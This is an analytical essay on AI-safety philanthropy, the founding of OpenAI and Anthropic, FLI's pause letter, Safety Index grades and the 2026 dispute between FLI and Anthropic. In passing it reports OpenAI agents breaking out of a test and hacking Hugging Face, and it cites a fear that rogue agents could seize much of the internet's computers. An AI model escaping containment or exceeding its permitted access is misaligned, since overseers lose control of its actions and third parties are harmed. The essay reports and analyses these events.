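By 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, was using these connections to argue that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to it. She traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried.

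Weiss-Blatt's research supports the claim that a few people paid for much of the movement, but it does not show that they created the public's distrust. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction had only a small effect, and every group still thought present harms were more likely, so people had reasons for distrust that were unrelated to these donors.

In September 2026 Crozier (2026) made the accusation more specific, writing in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were backing supposedly independent organisations that warn about AI. A month later Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, described Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as having close ties to many AI executives, "especially at Anthropic". Curi also reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48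 million on Democratic and Republican races in that election cycle. The donors included researchers at AI companies, one of them at OpenAI.

The ties are real, but the order of events counts against the simplest charge, that the warnings and the funding were meant to serve Anthropic. Russell warned about superintelligence in 2014, and Open Philanthropy first funded his centre in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. A subtler charge is more plausible. Anthropic favours some regulation, so a group that campaigns for the same rules helps the company whether or not it means to, and a group whose main funder is close to Anthropic may hesitate to criticise it. To show that this happens, somebody would have to find a group that softened its position after taking the money, because friendships and investments alone don't prove it.

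Some figures also combine spending on AI safety with spending on other causes. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a Bull Moose Project report, which says a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion. That is nearly 18 times the $330 million the foundation had given for AI safety by 2023. Even if its AI grants have grown quickly since then, most of the $5.9 billion must have gone to other causes, since the foundation also funds global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare.

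The accusers also have ties to AI companies. The same article quotes Nathan Leamer, who condemned the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". He runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president, Brockman, helped to finance. Curi reports that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The technology writer Molly White compares the spending by OpenAI's and Anthropic's political allies to a "tug-of-war between competitors". Anyone who dismisses a warning about AI because of a tie to Anthropic should, by the same standard, dismiss an accusation from someone tied to OpenAI.

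### Choosing whom to fund

Donors can shape a field by choosing whom to fund, without asking anyone to change their mind. Open Philanthropy chose Russell because he already shared its concerns, so he did not need to change his views to keep the grant. But a sceptic of equal standing would not have received money for a centre from the same donor, and students who wanted a job in the subject learned which opinions attracted funding.

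Campos and Schiff think the foundation's long and steady funding let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" throughout the field. They also cite the criticism that AI safety became nearly a monoculture. The evidence for this kind of influence is better than the evidence for secret direction, since the foundation published its reasons for choosing Russell. Most private philanthropy works this way. The ten foundations behind Humanity AI, for example, also choose people who share their view of the technology.

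Even a generous donor could do little about restrictions set by an institute's host. The hiring freeze at Oxford left much of Open Philanthropy's money for FHI unspent.

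## Whether the institutes restrained the developers or helped start the race

Open Philanthropy funded Russell's centre at Berkeley and, a year later, OpenAI. The institutes' ideas reached both people who feared AGI and people who wanted to build it. Supporters say the institutes gave developers norms of caution, supplied some of their safety researchers and kept them under public pressure. Some critics say the institutes helped start the companies they now oppose by convincing ambitious people that AGI was coming and mattered more than anything else.

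The institutes could have both helped start the race and later restrained the developers, because the two claims mostly concern different years. OpenAI started in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, while the most public attempts at restraint began with FLI's pause letter in 2023.

### Why the founders started OpenAI and Anthropic

In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. On 25 May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who had also recommended the book and had paid for FLI's grants, announced OpenAI with Altman that December.

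Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* to attract people to research on controlling AI, but Altman and Musk concluded that they should build AI themselves. A warning that one technology will decide humanity's future also gives readers a reason to want that technology in their own hands.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The remark fits the record of 2015, though Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone.

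The dates rule out much of the charge that the new institutes helped start the race. MIRI and FHI, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom led, are both older than the warnings of 2014. CHAI opened eight months after OpenAI, and CFI received its grant in the month OpenAI was announced, so neither can have helped to start the company. FLI contributed at most by drawing Musk further into the subject. Altman's email also gives Google's lead as a motive, which had nothing to do with any institute. He and Musk cared who built superintelligence because they feared it, and they acted in 2015 because Google was ahead.

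The fullest first-hand account of Anthropic's origins is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei writes that he was a biologist who moved into AI in 2014 because its progress convinced him it would become the best way to speed up medical research. He dates his work on AI's risks to 2016. He came to believe that the size of those risks depended on the choices of the people building AI, and that a careful company could lower them across the industry by example, which led to Anthropic.

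The essay credits no institute, and it omits that Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy and judging applications for FLI's grants in 2015, a year before the date he gives. He published the essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when he had good reason to present the company's origins favourably. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round. Anthropic would probably not exist if its founders had not worried about advanced AI, and some of them had learned about the subject among people close to the institutes. By 2021, however, they could have picked up the same worry inside OpenAI.

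The institutes helped to start two companies, but that does not show that they started the race. Google, Facebook and Baidu were already spending heavily on deep learning before OpenAI existed, DeepMind had been pursuing AGI since 2010, and Google's researchers invented the transformer in 2017. But Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 and did not release it to the public, while OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and forced its rivals to respond. Training on human feedback, a method developed by safety researchers, helped to make ChatGPT useful. OpenAI therefore probably brought the public race forward, perhaps by a year or more, and the older institutes deserve some of the responsibility, though nobody can say how much.

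### The pause letter of March 2023

FLI's letter of 22 March 2023 asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It proposed that the laboratories and outside experts use the pause to agree on shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

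No leading developer announced a pause. Musk signed the letter in the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was correcting a mistake in an early version of the letter rather than complying with it, and OpenAI went on extending GPT-4.

The Future of Life Institute fairly says the letter set off a global debate. Eight months later Britain held its summit on AI risks and opened its AI Safety Institute. The letter deserves only part of the credit, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the scientists' statement on extinction in May 2023 all pushed governments the same way within a few months. The letter got politicians and journalists to discuss a halt to AI development, but it did not bring one about.

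In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei still maintains that the pause the letter requested "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares using them to study the dangers of later systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong.

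This applies Ng's 2015 argument to 2023. It is a good reason to save a limited delay for when researchers have dangerous systems to examine. But it does not answer the letter's call for shared rules and outside audits, which companies could have started negotiating without better models. They began seriously proposing such measures in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

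FLI's next large appeal, a statement in October 2025, had no time limit. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The first signatories included Bengio, Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser.

The developers did not go on to endorse a ban, but by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once on identical terms that outsiders could verify. None of the companies promised to stop first or specified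 what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) summarises a week in September when 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council.

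The statement may have helped bring all this about, but there was a more immediate cause. On the first day of that week, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and pointed to the attack on Hugging Face that summer. Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind, neither of which was FLI's doing. One is the same attack, and the other is that AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer of 2026.

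### The AI Safety Index

FLI has graded the companies since 2024. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence about nine developers on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release, whether employees can safely report dangers, and how models perform on safety benchmarks. The evidence came from published documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in up to six domains, judging it against a fixed standard, not against the other companies. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

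The table gives the companies' grades overall and in two of the domains. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
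| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The grades depend a good deal on judgement. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the published grades. FLI also has to assume that the companies' official reports are truthful. It says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but Russell and David Krueger, a researcher in Montreal, have both supported its wider campaigns. Still, the results do not look like a simple attack on the industry, since the reviewers praised Anthropic's transparency and OpenAI's outside testing.

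Bad grades do not appear to have shamed companies into improving. Among the eight companies graded in both editions, one grade rose, three stayed level and four fell. The comparison is rough because FLI had added two indicators and a reviewer. But existential safety, which Fortune (2025) had singled out for its Ds and Fs in the winter edition, was still the weakest domain. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the Index began.

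Some practices did improve. Five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. FLI connects this with approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, which would have given the companies reason to write the documents even without being graded. Similarly, the reviewers advised OpenAI in July to assess a model's risks before using it widely inside the company, and by November OpenAI had described separate checks for internal use. But its agents had hacked Hugging Face during an internal test that summer, which would also have shown the company that it needed such checks.

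The Index has been more useful as a public record. Most of its indicators stay the same from one edition to the next, so readers can easily see when a developer has broken a promise. Critics used that record against Anthropic in November.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

At Asilomar in 2017, FLI polled invited researchers and other experts on its principles. In March 2026 it turned to churches, trade unions and political campaigners. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, describes a declaration of 33 principles that a coalition drafted in several workshops and ratified in New Orleans. Under these principles, AI would have no legal personhood, labels would have to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and executives responsible for certain serious harms would be criminally liable.

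*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, among others. Russell and Bengio endorsed it, as did Whittaker, who had co-founded the AI Now Institute to study present harms. FLI had thus allied with some of the people who had thought its agenda too remote from ordinary life, partly by adopting their subjects, such as work, children and the concentration of power.

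In FLI's poll, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Few people would say the opposite, so the figure is weak evidence of support for any particular law. Agreement on liability or personhood would be stronger evidence, but the press release gives figures only for the two most popular principles.

FLI had also started an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. When the Democrats won control of the Senate in November, FLI responded with a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning". The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters had many other concerns. To claim credit, FLI would at least have to show that opinions or votes shifted more where its advertisements ran than in similar places where they did not.

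### From helping developers to asking them to stop

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) moved gradually from working with developers to calling for limits on them. It began by planning a conference with DeepMind's founders, and in 2015 it started funding research that companies could use. Its Asilomar Principles would have allowed recursive self-improvement under strict controls. By its own account, FLI published a letter in June 2020 urging the European Commission to resist industry lobbying. The pause letter called for a six-month break, and the superintelligence statement for a ban with no fixed end.

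By September 2026 Aguirre, now FLI's president and chief executive, wanted every country to halt recursive self-improvement immediately. He also called for licences before companies develop or release a system, criminal liability for executives, and the exclusion of companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. FLI still wants AI tools that help scientists and cure diseases, as long as people can control them. It no longer expects companies to keep AI within those limits voluntarily, with good reason, because they have backed away from their own promises to pause.

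### The dispute with Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised it. The statement declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories say that the company warns that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

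The institutes are well represented among the signatories, who include Tegmark, Aguirre, Soares of MIRI, CHAI executive director Mark Nitzberg, and Price, who had co-founded CSER and directed CFI. Émile Torres, who had traced the institutes' ideas to eugenics, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Russell and Bengio are not on the published list.

The Future of Life Institute issued its own condemnation the same day, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In it, Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies on this point. Aguirre asks the company to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement at once and to press for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

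The evidence for this inconsistency is substantial. FLI cites Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company says its model Claude writes over 90% of its code. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause. The evidence of self-serving lobbying is more mixed. FLI says Anthropic would not back California's 2024 safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions, but Anthropic endorsed the state's later law, SB 53.

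Four months earlier, FLI's own Index had ranked Anthropic first, with a C+. The two judgements are compatible, since all the grades were poor and a company can publish more than its rivals while still moving too fast. But they send companies a mixed signal, because the most open company also gives its critics the most material. Part of FLI's case against Anthropic comes from Anthropic's own warnings.

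### What Amodei proposes

In his September essay, Amodei called for AI capabilities to grow more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over a large share of the internet's computers. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees; second, democratic governments and companies would jointly limit the pace; and third, the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

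Amodei's November essay also outlines a law. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host permanent evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

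Anthropic has taken some of these steps. It will wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it for research on better ones. It postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January, to protect them from theft and improve their alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety work, including several of the most senior people who had worked on capabilities.

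These are real losses, but they are small compared with the acceleration. The voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. If Anthropic works twice as fast as it did a year ago, it now makes about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. Even if all work stopped for six weeks, the company would lose only about three months of progress at the old pace.

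Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He argues that a leading company can pull others towards good practice, in what he calls a "race to the top". New employees tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take an interest. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

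In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes the risks worse but objects that Amodei leads the company that is winning. A rule that slows every company equally would preserve that company's lead. This is a good reason for somebody else to write the rules, but it does not show that Amodei's proposed rules are bad.

### Where FLI and Anthropic agree and disagree

| Question | FLI | Amodei |
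|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is recursive self-improvement? | It could create systems nobody can control | It could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI |
| What should happen to it? | Stop until research has made it safe | Continue under a speed limit |
| Should companies build superintelligence? | Not before scientists broadly agree it is safe | Continue, at a slower pace |
| Should outsiders work inside the companies? | Yes, as a first step | Yes, and Anthropic has begun |
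| Should the law be binding? | Yes, with licences and criminal liability | Yes, with risk assessments, tests and waiting periods |
| What about China? | Develop ways to verify a deal that includes China | Seek co-ordination and keep export controls |

They agree on more than the language used in November suggests. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), FLI's policy director, describes on-site inspectors and an international institution as "excellent first steps", but adds that governments must not protect the companies from lawsuits in return. Even the estimates of danger are not far apart, since FLI quotes Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

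FLI and Amodei disagree mainly about the burden of proof. FLI would forbid the most dangerous work until its developers showed that it was safe, while Amodei would let it continue, more slowly, unless an assessment showed that it was too dangerous. Both positions depend on beliefs that haven't been tested at the scale that matters. Amodei's is that a careful company can make the risk very small before a less careful one catches up, and FLI's is that governments can make all serious competitors stop, including those in China.

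### Telling influence from coincidence

Anthropic announced its delay twelve days after the MisAnthropic Statement, but it may well have made the decision before the critics spoke out, since Amodei had called for a slower pace in September and the company had intended to begin the training in November. It is even clearer that the critics didn't prompt his proposed law. According to FLI's own account, a draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October, a month before FLI asked the company to press for legislation.

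That draft may still provide the best sign of outside influence. FLI says experts criticised it for weakening state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states go further. If the draft was as FLI described it, Anthropic moved towards its critics on a specific point soon after they raised it. Comparing the two texts would show how far Anthropic moved, and internal messages could show why.

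Private messages are the strongest evidence. Without the emails from Musk's lawsuit, outsiders would know much less about why OpenAI began. Similar records from 2023 would show whether anyone at a leading company seriously considered the proposed pause. To test the claim that the institutes helped start the race, it would be most useful to know what the first employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had read, which meetings they had attended and what jobs they would have taken otherwise.

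The Index allows a more systematic test because its list of companies changes. Mistral received its first grade in 2026, and FLI planned to keep DeepSeek for only one more edition. If grading works, Mistral should improve more on the practices FLI measures than on similar ones it doesn't, and DeepSeek should slip after FLI stops grading it. With two companies, the result would only be suggestive, and new laws could also explain any change. A survey of job candidates could provide better data. If Amodei is right that candidates make companies copy each other's safety practices, the survey could ask people who turned down an offer whether the company's grade influenced them and whether they told the company.
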